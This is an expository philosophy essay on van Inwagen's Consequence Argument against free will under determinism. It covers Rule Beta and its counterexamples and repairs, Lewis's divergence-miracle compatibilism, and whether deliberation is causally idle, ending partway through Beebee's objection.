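# The Consequence Argument and Whether Deliberation Is Causally Idle under Determinism

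## What determinism says, and two conclusions drawn from it

The Consequence Argument is an argument about free will whose conclusion is that if determinism is true, nobody has ever been able to do anything except what they actually did. Under determinism, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events long before our birth. We have no say over those events or the laws, so we have no say over what follows from them, including our own acts.

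Peter van Inwagen, the American philosopher who named the argument, thought of it in the autumn of 1965. As he recalls in *Thinking about Free Will*, a fellow graduate student had just told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He then had great trouble publishing the argument because referees thought its conclusion was plainly false. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 1975, and his book *An Essay on Free Will* came out in 1983.

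Many people, when they first encounter determinism, also conclude that working out what to do accomplishes nothing, because the outcome is already settled. This conclusion is easy to confuse with van Inwagen's, but an argument for one may not support the other.

### What determinism is

Kadri Vihvelin gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails a complete description of the world at every other time. Entailment is a matter of logic: there is no possible way for the description and the laws to be true and the rest false. Write P for the complete state of the world at some moment in the distant past, L for all the laws, and A for any truth about what happens later. Determinism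 then comes to this, for every such A:

Necessarily, if P and L, then A.

The "necessarily" applies to the whole conditional. A itself need not be a necessary truth, since it could have been false if the past or the laws had been different.

In van Inwagen's *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009), someone making a decision seems to stand at a fork, with several roads leading away. If determinism is true, only one of those roads connects to the road already travelled. The others come very close, but crossing the gap would take a miracle, an event contrary to the laws of nature. Van Inwagen also asks what would happen if God rolled the universe back to noon on 11 March 1893 and let it run again. Under determinism, the same two world wars, the same assassination in Dallas, and the same reader of his book would follow every time.

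The definition of determinism has to cover the whole world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer imagines a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet reached it. Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, though older writers often treated the two as the same. If the basic laws are only probabilistic, every event may still have a cause that raised its probability without guaranteeing it.

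Physicists have not settled whether our world is deterministic. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue that physics offers no good evidence for determinism and a good deal against it, while Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, points to pilot-wave theories, deterministic versions of quantum mechanics that agree with experiment. The Consequence Argument does not depend on the answer, because it concludes only that *if* determinism is true, nobody could have done otherwise.

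### Mara's call

Suppose Mara has had a fever for three days. At five in the afternoon she weighs whether to call her doctor. He will probably tell her to rest and drink water, and she hates to make a fuss, but her temperature has risen since the morning and the practice closes at six. She decides that the rising temperature matters more and calls him.

Mara's world is deterministic. Its state a thousand years before her birth, together with its laws, entails that she calls. Her call is *settled* only in the sense that the past and the laws entail it before she acts, although people often read three other ideas into the word.

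One is fatalism, the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does or thinks. According to Hoefer, the fatalist's outcome is guaranteed by the will of the gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose in the universe, not by the ordinary working of natural laws. If Mara were fated to speak to her doctor that evening, she would speak to him even if she never touched the phone, perhaps because he happened to ring her. The ancient Idle Argument, which concludes that a sick person has no reason to call a doctor, relies on fate in this sense. Determinism gives no such guarantee. In Mara's world the past and the laws entail her fever, worry and decision as well as the call, but the definition of determinism does not settle whether a call would have come without them.

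Statements about the future may already be true. Suppose that on Monday it was true that Mara would call on Tuesday. Vihvelin reports almost universal agreement among philosophers that it does not follow that she had to call, because a statement can be true without being necessary. Determinism does imply that there are truths about all our future acts, but there could be such truths without determinism too. So anyone who thinks determinism threatens free will has to find the threat in the past and the laws, not in the mere existence of these truths, as the fatalist does.

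People have tended to hear "determined" as "predictable" since the early nineteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Hoefer replies that no intelligence inside a world like ours, even an infinite one, could have the computing power to do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* accepts a weaker link, on which a being who knew all of P and L, and could reason well enough, would never get the future wrong. If Hoefer is right, that being would have to be outside the world it was predicting. Predictability does not imply determinism either. Mara's sister may know that Mara will call, but her confidence is not evidence about the laws of physics.

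### No choice, and idle

The no-choice conclusion is that Mara has no choice about calling, meaning that she calls and neither she nor anyone else was ever able to make it otherwise. The idleness conclusion is that her weighing of reasons is causally idle, because the call was settled before she began.

Van Inwagen argues only for the no-choice conclusion. In *The Powers of Rational Beings* he calls a fact "untouchable" if no human being can do anything about it, or ever could have, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. Examples are the facts that 317 is prime and that there were once dinosaurs. He argues that if determinism is true, every fact is untouchable, including the fact that he was writing that book. This is a claim about what people are able to do, and it leaves open what their thinking brings about. Van Inwagen seems to think that deliberation has important effects, since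 he remarks that if he never deliberated he would starve in a state of nature and would probably end up in an institution in a civilized society.

Vihvelin also treats it as an error to infer from determinism that choice is useless, and says that people on both sides of the free will debate widely agree. Their agreement doesn't prove that the inference is an error, and it covers only part of what "idle" might mean. The word has at least four senses here, and the idleness conclusion can be plausible in one and indefensible in another.

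Deliberation is idle in the most literal sense if it does not cause the act. Mara's weighing would then go on at the same time as the call and contribute nothing to it. Some experiments on the brain raise serious worries of this kind, because they seem to leave less to conscious decision than we suppose. So does physicalism, the view that everything is physical, since on some versions of it thoughts may lack the causal powers we credit them with. But as Vihvelin notes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, these worries have nothing to do with determinism. They would be just as serious in a world full of chance.

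A person might mean instead that deliberation makes no difference, so that Mara would have called anyway. Something can be a cause and still be idle in this sense, as in a variation on a thought experiment that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969 for a dispute about moral responsibility. In this version, a hidden watcher wants Mara to call and can control her brain. If she starts to decide against calling, he will step in. She decides to call for her own reasons, so he never has to. Her deliberation causes the call, but she would still have called if it had been going the other way. Some philosophers will object to the example because they think a cause must make a difference. In any case, the example depends on the watcher, and determinism as defined does not imply that there is one.

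In the third sense, deliberation might be pointless to someone who believes in determinism, because such a person thinks only one course is really possible. Van Inwagen describes being in a room with a single door and hearing a click that may have been the lock. Until he knows whether the door is locked, he says, he can try to decide whether to get up and test it, but he cannot try to decide whether to leave. He concludes that nobody can deliberate between two acts without believing that both are possible for them. Even if he is right, this shows only what a person must believe in order to deliberate. It poses no problem for Mara if she has never thought about determinism, and it does not show that deliberation, once under way, has no effect.

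Last, "idle" can mean that deliberation is not the ultimate source of the act. Mara's reasoning led to the call, but earlier events led to her reasoning, and others to those, back to a time before there were any people. Determinism implies this almost by definition. It is much harder to say whether it matters. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whom Vihvelin quotes, held that each of us, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved", someone who causes things to happen without being caused to do so. On a view like his, Mara lacks something important if her world is deterministic. But someone who holds that view can still grant that her thinking was fully effective, just as a domino in the middle of a row is needed to make the last one fall even though it did not start the row falling.

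I suspect that much of the appeal of the idleness conclusion comes from shifting between these senses, and Vihvelin's account of the common reaction suggests the same.

### Where philosophers stand

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. By "free will" van Inwagen means that people are at least sometimes able to do more than one thing. Compatibilists need not believe in determinism, and many have no opinion about it. Libertarianism, unrelated here to the political doctrine, is the view that incompatibilism is true and we have free will, so determinism must be false. Those who deny free will fall into two main groups. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who think determinism is true, or near enough, and that we therefore lack free will. Others think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or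 not determinism is true.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers about free will in its latest survey. Of 1,758 respondents, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*, 2020). Most of the others were undecided, preferred another view or found the question too unclear to answer. The 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers than the 2009 one. On a like-for-like comparison, the compatibilist share rose from 59.1% to 62.8%.

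These numbers are less reliable than they look. Commenting on the 2009 results, van Inwagen complained that many philosophers had come to use "compatibilism" for the thesis that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism. Some of them would concede that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise but deny that responsibility requires it, so on his definition they may not be compatibilists. He also reports the impression of a well-informed colleague, Ted Warfield, that most analytic philosophers are compatibilists while most of those who have worked on free will are incompatibilists. That is one person's impression from the 1990s, though Vihvelin likewise describes the specialist literature as dominated by incompatibilists. The figures also don't show how many philosophers think deliberation is idle, because the question was about free will, and libertarians, compatibilists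 and hard determinists can all believe that Mara called because she thought it over.

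## Setting out the argument and checking its rule of inference

Carl Ginet published a version of the Consequence Argument in 1966, and David Wiggins published another in 1973, two years before van Inwagen's paper. In *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen gave three formal versions, and he thought that either all of them succeed or all of them fail.

All three give a more rigorous version of the argument that Mara's call is not up to her because it follows from the past and the laws, neither of which is up to her. The argument depends on this inference, but it isn't obvious why having no choice about some facts should mean having no choice about everything that follows from them. Any formal version has to supply a principle that explains why it does.

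### The judge who kept his hand down

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagined a judge who would have stopped an execution by raising his right hand at a certain moment, the sign of special clemency in his country. After calm deliberation he kept his hand down, and the criminal died. The judge was not tied up or paralysed, and nobody had drugged, hypnotised or threatened him. Van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

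The argument uses the phrase "render a proposition false". Saying that someone could have reached Chicago by midnight means that he could have rendered false the proposition that he did not. Suppose the judge kept his hand down at some moment but could have raised it. The true description of the world at that moment includes his hand being down, so he could have rendered that description false. Under determinism, the state of the world before his birth and the laws of nature together entail the description, so he could have rendered that combination false as well. But he could do nothing about the world before his birth, so he would have to have been able to render the laws false, and nobody can do that. If a physicist can build a machine that would push protons past the speed of light, then it was never a law that nothing travels faster than light, even if she never builds the machine.

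The argument relies on two principles. The first is that anyone who can render a proposition false can also render false any proposition that entails it. The second is that if two propositions are true and one is entirely about the time before an agent was born, an agent who can render their conjunction false can render the other proposition false. Van Inwagen's example conjoins the proposition that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 with the proposition that Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska. If both are true, he can render the conjunction false only if he can visit Alaska.

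### The seven lines

The best-known version, the third in the 1983 book, does without the judge. It uses an operator, N, where "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern it:

- **Rule Alpha:** from "p is logically necessary", infer Np.
- **Rule Beta:** from Np and N(if p, then q), infer Nq.

Alpha reflects the idea that nobody has a choice about the truths of logic and mathematics. Van Inwagen supported Beta with examples. Suppose that the sun explodes in the year 2000, that if it does, all life on earth ends that year, and that nobody has any choice about either of these facts. It seems to follow that nobody has any choice about whether life on earth ends in 2000. The "if" here is the material conditional, so "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

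Let P and L stand for the past and the laws as before, where P describes a moment before there were any people, and let A be "Mara calls her doctor".

1. Necessarily, if P and L, then A. *Determinism implies this.*
2. Necessarily, if P, then (if L, then A). *This is line 1 rearranged, so that the past and the laws come in one at a time.*
3. N(if P, then (if L, then A)). *By Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.*
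4. NP. *Premise: nobody has, or ever had, a choice about what the world was like before there were people.*
5. N(if L, then A). *By Beta, from lines 3 and 4. Nobody has a choice about whether Mara calls if the laws hold.*
6. NL. *Premise: nobody has, or ever had, a choice about the laws.*
7. NA. *By Beta, from lines 5 and 6. Mara calls, and neither she nor anyone else ever had a choice about it.*

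We could put any other truth in place of A and reach line 7 in the same way. This is how van Inwagen generalizes from one phone call to the conclusion that under determinism nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

People sometimes suspect the argument of a simple fallacy, that of reasoning from "necessarily, if p, then q" and "p" to "necessarily, q". Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it does not follow that the rain is necessary, because the weather might have been different. Going straight from line 1 and the bare truth of P and L to "necessarily, Mara calls" would be the same mistake, since Mara might not have called if the past had been different.

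The inference is valid, however, when both premises begin with "necessarily", since "necessarily, p" and "necessarily, if p, then q" together entail "necessarily, q". Beta has this form, with N in place of "necessarily". Lines 4 and 6 of the derivation introduce the past and the laws with N already attached, and the argument concludes only that nobody has a choice about the call, not that the call is a necessary truth. The argument therefore does not commit a simple modal fallacy.

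Beta can look like a valid rule without being one, because having no choice about something is much weaker than its being logically necessary. Van Inwagen relied on intuition to support Beta. He wrote in 1983 that he knew of no accepted rule from which he could deduce it, and he called the prospect of proving it bleak (Hausmann 2025, *How to Make Beta Better*).

Some early critics argued that Beta fails because of what "able" means. Suppose that being able to do something just means that you would do it if you tried. Then lines 4 and 6 are true, because nobody who tried to alter the remote past or the laws would succeed, but line 7 is false, because Mara would have kept off the phone if she had tried to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this did not persuade incompatibilists. They found Beta more plausible than any such account of ability, and even compatibilists had abandoned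 the simplest accounts. To persuade them, a critic needed a counterexample that did not depend on a particular account of ability.

### An untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson produced a counterexample to Beta. They began by showing that anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must also accept agglomeration, the rule that lets us infer N(p and q) from Np and Nq. "If p, then, if q, then p and q" is a truth of logic, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Given Np, Beta then yields N(if q, then p and q). Given Nq as well, a second use of Beta yields N(p and q).

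Agglomeration, the inference from Np and Nq to N(p and q), fails in the following case. A coin lies on a table and nobody tosses it, although someone could have. Let p be "the coin does not fall heads" and q be "the coin does not fall tails". Both are true. Nobody could choose to make the coin fall heads, so Np is true, and nobody could choose to make it fall tails, so Nq is true. By agglomeration, nobody had a choice about whether the coin fell neither heads nor tails. But somebody did have a choice about that, because tossing the coin would have made it fall one way or the other.

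We can trace the failure to a particular use of Beta. Consider the conditional "if the coin does not fall tails, it falls neither way". This would be false only if the coin fell heads, and nobody can choose that. So nobody has a choice about the conditional, and nobody has a choice about its first half, that the coin does not fall tails. Yet somebody has a choice about its second half, that the coin falls neither way. Since Alpha is very hard to doubt, we have to reject Beta.

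The coin example does not rely on determinism or any compatibilist theory, which is probably why it succeeded where earlier objections had not. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that Beta, as he had stated it, is invalid.

McKay and Johnson did not show that Mara has a choice if her world is deterministic. An invalid rule can still have good instances, and the past and the laws are not much like the two sides of a coin. But van Inwagen had used Beta to justify the step to his conclusion, and he now needed a better justification.

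### Repairs

Someone who can toss a coin cannot ensure heads, but she can do something that might result in heads. Van Inwagen's repair uses this difference. He now calls a truth untouchable if there is nothing anyone can do, or ever could have done, such that it might be false if they did it. This makes precise the informal notion of an untouchable fact in *The Powers of Rational Beings*. If we read "Np" as "p is untouchable", the coin is no longer a counterexample to agglomeration. Someone was able to toss it, and if she had, it might have fallen heads, and it might have fallen tails. So neither "the coin does not fall heads" nor "the coin does not fall tails" is untouchable, and both premises of the inference are false.

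Michael Huemer proposed in 2000 that we read "Np" as "p, no matter what anyone does". That is, p is true, and for every act that anyone is able to perform, p would still be true if they performed it. This is equivalent to van Inwagen's reading, given Lewis's definition of "might" conditionals. Lewis took "if she tossed the coin, it might fall heads" to mean that "if she tossed the coin, it would not fall heads" is false. So if there is no available act under which p might be false, p would remain true under all of them.

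Others left N alone and changed the rule. In 1987 David Widerker had already suggested requiring a necessary link between p and q:

From Np and "necessarily, if p, then q", infer Nq.

Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield adopted this rule in 1998, and it shortens the argument to three lines. Nobody has a choice about whether P and L are both true. Necessarily, if P and L, then Mara calls. So nobody has a choice about whether Mara calls. The coin case is not a counterexample to this rule, because "if the coin does not fall tails, it falls neither way" is true but not necessarily true. The rule is also close to what van Inwagen used in 1975, since his principle that whoever can falsify a proposition can falsify anything that entails it is the same idea in contrapositive form.

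In this repair, Finch and Warfield assume N(P and L), which they saw might be a stronger assumption than van Inwagen's separate assumptions of NP and NL. Given the coin example, we cannot take for granted that having no choice about each of two things means having no choice about their conjunction. A compatibilist could agree that neither the past nor the laws are up to Mara and still not accept that she has no choice about the two together. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, tries to assume less in a different way, by strengthening the reading of one premise and leaving the other weak.

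Many writers prefer a reading of "Np" between the original and van Inwagen's repair: p is true, and nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, p *would* be false. On this reading the coin still refutes agglomeration, since a toss would falsify "the coin falls neither way" but might not falsify "the coin does not fall heads". Widerker's rule survives. But Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, found that this reading conflicts with common views about counterfactuals. Suppose Sally tosses the coin and it falls heads. We want to say that she had no control over which way it fell. But on the logics of Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and John Pollock, it follows that if she tossed the coin, it would fall heads. So she did something such that, if she did it, "the coin does not fall heads" would be false, and on this reading that amounts to control over the result.

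One way to avoid the clash is to reject the principle that turns "she tossed it and it fell heads" into "if she tossed it, it would fall heads". Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, rejects it for his own reasons. If he is going to take a nap this afternoon, the principle implies that if he took a nap, the result would be precisely the actual world, down to the last atom, and he finds that incredible. Waldrop thinks that rejecting the principle has a theoretical drawback. The "might" reading avoids the clash more directly, because on that reading Sally could do something about heads all along. But it departs from ordinary speech, in which nobody has a choice about how a fair coin lands.

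### A proof of the repaired rule

Van Inwagen accepts the repaired Beta, but the coin counterexample has left him much less confident in it than he once was in the original. Hausmann argues that van Inwagen should be much more confident, because the repaired rule follows from the standard logic of counterfactuals.

The proof builds on Alexander Pruss's 2013 proof of Widerker's rule, which relies on a principle called weakening. Suppose that p would still be true if Mara stayed off the phone, and that p entails q. Then q would also be true if she stayed off the phone. The same holds for every act of every person, so q is untouchable whenever p is. This doesn't yet prove Beta, where the link between p and q may be contingent.

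To derive Beta, suppose that both p and "if p, then q" are untouchable. Pick any person and any act she is able to perform. If she performed it, p and "if p, then q" would both still be true. By a rule of Lewis's logic, if several things would all be true under some supposition, then whatever follows logically from them would also be true under it. Since q follows from p and "if p, then q", q would be true if she performed the act. We chose the person and the act arbitrarily, so the same holds for everyone and everything they are able to do. And q is in fact true, since p and "if p, then q" are. Therefore q is untouchable.

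The proof uses only that one rule for counterfactuals, some elementary logic, and rules for "every" and "some", for which Hausmann deliberately picks a cautious set that does not assume that every name refers to something. It does not rely on the principle about Sally's toss. Some logicians reject Lewis's rule, but their objection concerns counterfactuals that begin with an impossibility, such as "if 7 were even". Every counterfactual in the proof begins with someone doing something she is able to do, and what a person is able to do is at least possible, so the objection does not apply.

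Agglomeration is also valid, for the same reason. If p and q would each still be true whatever anyone did, then so would their conjunction. Finch and Warfield's single premise about the past and the laws therefore follows from van Inwagen's two premises, which removes the worry about combining them.

The result depends on one reading of N. Hausmann had himself argued in 2018 that Beta is invalid if we understand "no choice" in terms of what a person's acts explain, a reading that may be closer to what we ordinarily mean. Blum (2003), in *The Core of the Consequence Argument*, argued that an improved version of the argument, stated in terms of which truths people can ensure, leads to fatalism just as the classical version does. If Blum is right, the improved version would imply that people have no choice whether or not determinism is true, so no incompatibilist who believes in free will could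 use it.

Even on the reading that works, "able to falsify" has become a technical notion with some strange consequences. In Hausmann's example, a barber named Bart is shaving himself. Bart is able to shave himself, and if he did, the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5 might be false, because he does shave himself and the proposition is false. So Bart counts as able to falsify it, and the same goes for any other falsehood. This does not harm the proof, because the propositions about the past and the laws are true. But Benjamin Schnieder has complained that the argument gets its force from premises that seem obvious in ordinary language. If we substitute a technical notion, we need to check that they are still obvious. Lewis was content with any meaning that would serve van Inwagen's purpose.

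Schnieder has a point, and it affects where the argument is now open to attack. In the ordinary sense, "nobody has a choice about the laws" means something like "nobody can decide what the laws will be", which nobody disputes. In the repaired sense, it means that if anyone had done anything they are able to do, the laws would still have been as they are. Suppose Mara was able to stay off the phone and her world is deterministic. Then P, L and her staying off the phone cannot all be true. So if she had stayed off it, either the remote past or the laws might have been different, and at least one of NP and NL is false in the repaired sense. A compatibilist who thinks Mara could have refrained has no reason to grant both.

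The repair therefore helps van Inwagen less than it may seem to, because it secures the rule by strengthening the premises. Hausmann acknowledges that the proof concerns only validity, and he leaves open whether the premises are true. Beebee (2002), in *Reply to Huemer on the Consequence Argument*, had already accepted that Huemer's version is valid and criticised his defence of its premises. Lewis's well-known reply to van Inwagen also concerns the premises.

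The same disagreement appears if we drop Beta. Michael Slote, who thought the rule mistaken, objected that every version of the argument depends on it. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, replied with a version that instead uses two principles about ability. You cannot do something if doing it would require that some fact about the past had not been a fact, and you cannot do it if it would require that some actual law did not hold. Under determinism, had Mara not called, either the past or the laws would have been different, so she could not have refrained.

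This argument has the gap that the coin example exposed. We cannot infer from "if she tossed it, it would fall heads or tails" that it would fall heads, or that it would fall tails. Similarly, it might be true that if Mara had not called, the past or the laws would have been different, but neither true that the past would have been different nor true that the laws would have been. In that case neither principle applies. We can close the gap by replacing "would" with "might" in both principles, but they then come to much the same as the repaired NP and NL. Whether Beta is valid does not settle whether incompatibilism is true.

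### Which deterministic worlds it covers

Even if the rule is valid and the premises are true, the argument may not prove incompatibilism, which is the claim that no possible deterministic world contains free will. Line 4 of the derivation is plausible because P describes a time before there were any people, but determinism does not guarantee that there was such a time. A deterministic world might have contained people at every moment of an infinite past, and the derivation would not apply to that world. Waldrop, citing Joseph Campbell (2007) and Brian Cutter (2017) on this point, takes the argument to establish only that, in the actual world, either determinism is false or no one has free will.

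We cannot fix this just by choosing a later moment for P. "NP" means that no one has, *or ever had*, any choice about P. If P describes Mara's world at noon on the day she called, it includes the results of many decisions, and anyone who believes in free will would say that at least some of the people who made them had a choice.

Warfield (2000), in *A New Argument for Incompatibilism*, had made a similar but more general complaint. To prove that one thing *necessarily* follows from another, we may assume the first and derive the second, but we may use only necessary truths along the way. Suppose Mara has a fever and her thermometer happens to work. We can derive that it reads high, but a high reading doesn't necessarily follow from her fever, because the thermometer could have been broken. Similarly, van Inwagen assumes determinism, adds that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws,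 and derives that nobody has a choice about anything. He defends those additions as true, but not as necessary. The most he can then conclude is the material conditional that if determinism is true, there is no free will, which is automatically true in any world where determinism is false.

Our world had dinosaurs long before it had people, so we can accept line 4 as it stands if we want to know whether determinism would rob *us* of free will. It would also be odd if Mara's freedom depended on whether anyone was alive ten billion years before her. A compatibilist who accepted that determinism takes away free will in every world with an early period empty of people, and held out only for worlds without one, would have given up nearly everything that made the view attractive. Still, the objection is correct that the seven lines don't prove that determinism rules out free will in every possible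 world, and incompatibilists have had to do more work to establish that general claim.

Some of that work predates the objection. In the 1975 argument the past only has to be earlier than the judge's own birth, so it does not matter who else was alive at the time. This covers a world in which people have always existed but each of them was born, though not a person who has always existed. Fischer and Ravizza's principle about the past covers that person too, because it concerns whatever came before the act, and even someone who had always existed would have a past in that sense.

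Van Inwagen's 2025 version meets both complaints and uses neither N nor Beta. He calls a possible world a "might-world" if someone is able to do something such that, if they did it, that world might be the actual one. He then assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and shares at least one momentary state with it. Suppose that Mara was able to stay off the phone. Then some world in which she stays off it is a might-world, so it has the actual laws and is exactly like the actual world at some moment. But van Inwagen defines a deterministic world as one that no other world matches in both respects. If the actual world is deterministic, this might-world must therefore be the actual world, in which Mara calls, so she was not able to stay off the phone.

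The shared moment can come at any time, including one when people were making decisions, so the argument applies to worlds that have always had people in them. It also meets Warfield's demand for necessity. Both assumptions concern relations between possible worlds, and those relations do not depend on which world is actual. Van Inwagen therefore argues that the assumptions, if true, are necessarily true.

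This gives incompatibilists the general conclusion they want, if the two assumptions are true. Van Inwagen calls the two assumptions substantive metaphysical theses. He cannot believe that anyone could act so that the actual past would turn out not to have been the past, but he does not accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious.

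## Checking the premise about the laws of nature

In a deterministic world, if Mara had put the phone back in her bag instead of calling, the past and the laws could not both have been as they were. Perhaps the laws would have held throughout and the past would have been different all the way back. Or perhaps the past would have been the same until just before she decided, when something would have happened that the actual laws rule out.

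A compatibilist who believes that Mara could have put the phone away has to choose between these answers. David Lewis, whose logic of counterfactuals supports the repaired Beta, argued in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that the laws would have been different in such a case. Van Inwagen calls the paper the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism, though he thinks it fails.

### The hand on the desk

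Lewis has just put his hand down on his desk. He supposes that the past and the laws entail that he put it down, and he maintains that he was still able to raise it. He admits that if he had raised it, something would have broken a law of nature. This sounds like a claim to superhuman powers, and Lewis replies by separating two theses:

- **The weak thesis:** Lewis is able to do something such that, if he did it, some event would break a law.
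- **The strong thesis:** Lewis is able to break a law. That is, he can do something that would itself break a law or would cause an event that did.

Lewis accepts the weak thesis and denies the strong one. He explains the difference by comparing breaking a law to breaking a window or a promise. If he can throw a stone at a window, he can break the window, because his throw would cause it to break. If he has promised not to throw the stone, he can also break the promise, because the throw itself would break it. Breaking a law of nature in either way would take an extraordinary power. He would have to throw a stone so hard that it flew faster than light, or so hard that his own hand did. Lewis says he can do neither.

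The law-breaking event that Lewis does admit would have come before his act. He did not actually raise his hand, so if he had, history would have departed from its actual course before the hand began to rise. A few extra neurons might have fired in his brain, for example, after which everything would have followed the actual laws, leading to the raised hand. Lewis calls such an event a divergence miracle. It would have caused his act rather than resulted from it.

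"Miracle" is a misleading word for the extra firing, because Lewis thinks that a law is at least a regularity without exceptions, so nothing ever breaks a law of its own world. The extra firing would break a law of the actual world, but if it had happened, the generalisation it violated would have been at best what Lewis calls an "almost-law".

Lewis thought history would branch in this way because of his general theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to ours. *Laws of Nature and Free Will* (Merlussi 2017) sets out how Lewis ranked the kinds of similarity. It matters most to avoid large, widespread violations of law, then to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then to avoid small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. If Mara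 puts her phone away after a tiny miracle, her world matches the actual one exactly until the miracle. If she puts it away without any miracle, her world never matches the actual one exactly, because two worlds with the same deterministic laws that differ at one time differ at every time. The world with the tiny miracle is therefore more similar to ours.

The miracle can come before the last moment. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, imagines that she stays at her desk for half an hour, and asks what would have happened if she had been in the pub ten minutes from now. She could have sat still until the last instant, then vanished and reappeared in the doorway, but a huge number of molecules would have had to break the laws. If she had suddenly wanted a beer five minutes earlier, only a few neurons would have had to. The earlier branching gives up a few minutes of perfect match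 with the actual world but avoids a big miracle, so that is how she would have got there.

Lewis had published this ranking in 1979 to deal with a problem unrelated to free will, so one cannot accuse him of inventing divergence miracles to rescue compatibilism. It seems that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where a tiny miracle stops the signal looks far more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis answered that the resemblance would only be rough. Making the two histories match exactly again would take a large violation of law, because a miracle would have to remove every trace of what Nixon had done.

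### Two senses of "render false"

Van Inwagen's 1975 argument about the judge who kept his hand down relies on the laws in two steps. The first is that if the judge could have rendered false the combination of the past and the laws, he could have rendered the laws false. The second is that he could not have rendered the laws false. Lewis lets van Inwagen give "render false" any meaning, as long as it stays the same throughout, but thinks no meaning makes both steps acceptable.

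In the weak sense, the judge can render a proposition false if he can do something such that, if he did it, some event would falsify the proposition. If he had raised his hand, a divergence miracle would have falsified the laws a moment earlier. So in this sense he could have rendered the laws false, and van Inwagen's claim that he could not is mistaken. The repaired N uses nearly this sense, so Lewis's reply threatens line 6 of the derivation, the claim that nobody has a choice about the laws, but not Beta.

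To render a proposition false in the strong sense, the judge would have to falsify it by his own act or by something that act caused. Lewis says that an event falsifies a proposition if the event cannot possibly occur while the proposition is true. Very plausibly, the judge could not have rendered the laws false in this sense. But the other step is doubtful. The past and the laws together entail that his hand stays down, so raising it would falsify the combination. It would not falsify the laws by themselves, because judges with different histories often raise their hands without breaking the laws of nature.

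Van Inwagen supported this step with an example involving the Spanish Armada and a visit to Alaska. Lewis replies that the example cannot help, because it does not separate the two senses. If van Inwagen can go to Alaska, going there would itself falsify the proposition that he never goes. Merlussi takes Lewis to have shown only that van Inwagen gave no good reason for the step. To show that the step is false, Lewis would also have to establish that nothing else the judge could have done would have falsified the laws, and his theory of counterfactuals does not guarantee that.

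### Elijah in Babylon

Van Inwagen replied in 2004 that Lewis's view still implies that ordinary people can perform miracles. Suppose the prophet Elijah is in Jerusalem and ten minutes later he is in Babylon. A man's being in Babylon is consistent with the laws, so by Lewis's definition Elijah's being there falsifies no law. But it would plainly be a miracle. Van Inwagen defines a miracle as an event that is inconsistent with the laws together with the whole truth about the past. If determinism is true, Mara's putting the phone away fits that definition, so anyone who thinks she was able to do it must think she was able to perform a miracle.

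The example shows that Lewis's definition is too narrow, and Beebee criticises it on the same grounds, but van Inwagen's definition is too broad. Suppose someone turns water into wine at a wedding and the guests wake up with headaches, which are an ordinary effect of wine. The past now contains an event that the laws exclude, so anything that happens afterwards is inconsistent with the past and the laws together. By van Inwagen's definition, the headaches are therefore miracles too. Mara's act is like the headaches, since it follows from the divergence miracle in the ordinary way.

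A reviewer of van Inwagen's collection *Thinking about Free Will* defends Lewis differently. To be able to make something happen, in the ordinary sense, is to be able to do something that would cause it or amount to it. Lewis agrees that we cannot make a miracle happen in that sense. He attributes to us only the ability to do something such that, if we did it, a miracle would already have occurred. Van Inwagen could say that even this ability is incredible, but the reviewer answers that we have no firm intuitions about abilities of this kind, and that they look harmless where we can test them.

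His test case is a woman called Alice, who has a button in front of her, has no desire to press it, and does not press it. She says that of course she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to, since she would have had no other reason to press it. So Alice was able to press the button, and if she had, the recent past would have been slightly different, though nobody thinks she can change the past.

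Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button, because he holds that we cannot do what we have no desire to do. Most people will find the reviewer's verdict more natural. Still, we aren't told how the missing desire would have arisen, and for all we know it could have arisen without breaking any law. Alice's case makes Lewis's kind of ability seem less strange, but an incompatibilist can accept her story and still think that the laws are a different case. However, van Inwagen can no longer rely on the common conviction that nobody works miracles, since Lewis shares it.

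### A bid that nobody made

Beebee's objection is harder for Lewis to answer because she accepts his theory of counterfactuals and argues from it. She imagines herself at an auction, where someone has just bid slightly more than her limit for a house she badly wants, and she decides not to raise her hand. Lewis would say that she was able to raise it, and that if she had, a divergence miracle would have happened first. But the miracle could have been her decision to raise her hand, and deciding is something she does. If she was able to decide the other way, she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law, and the strong thesis is true of her.

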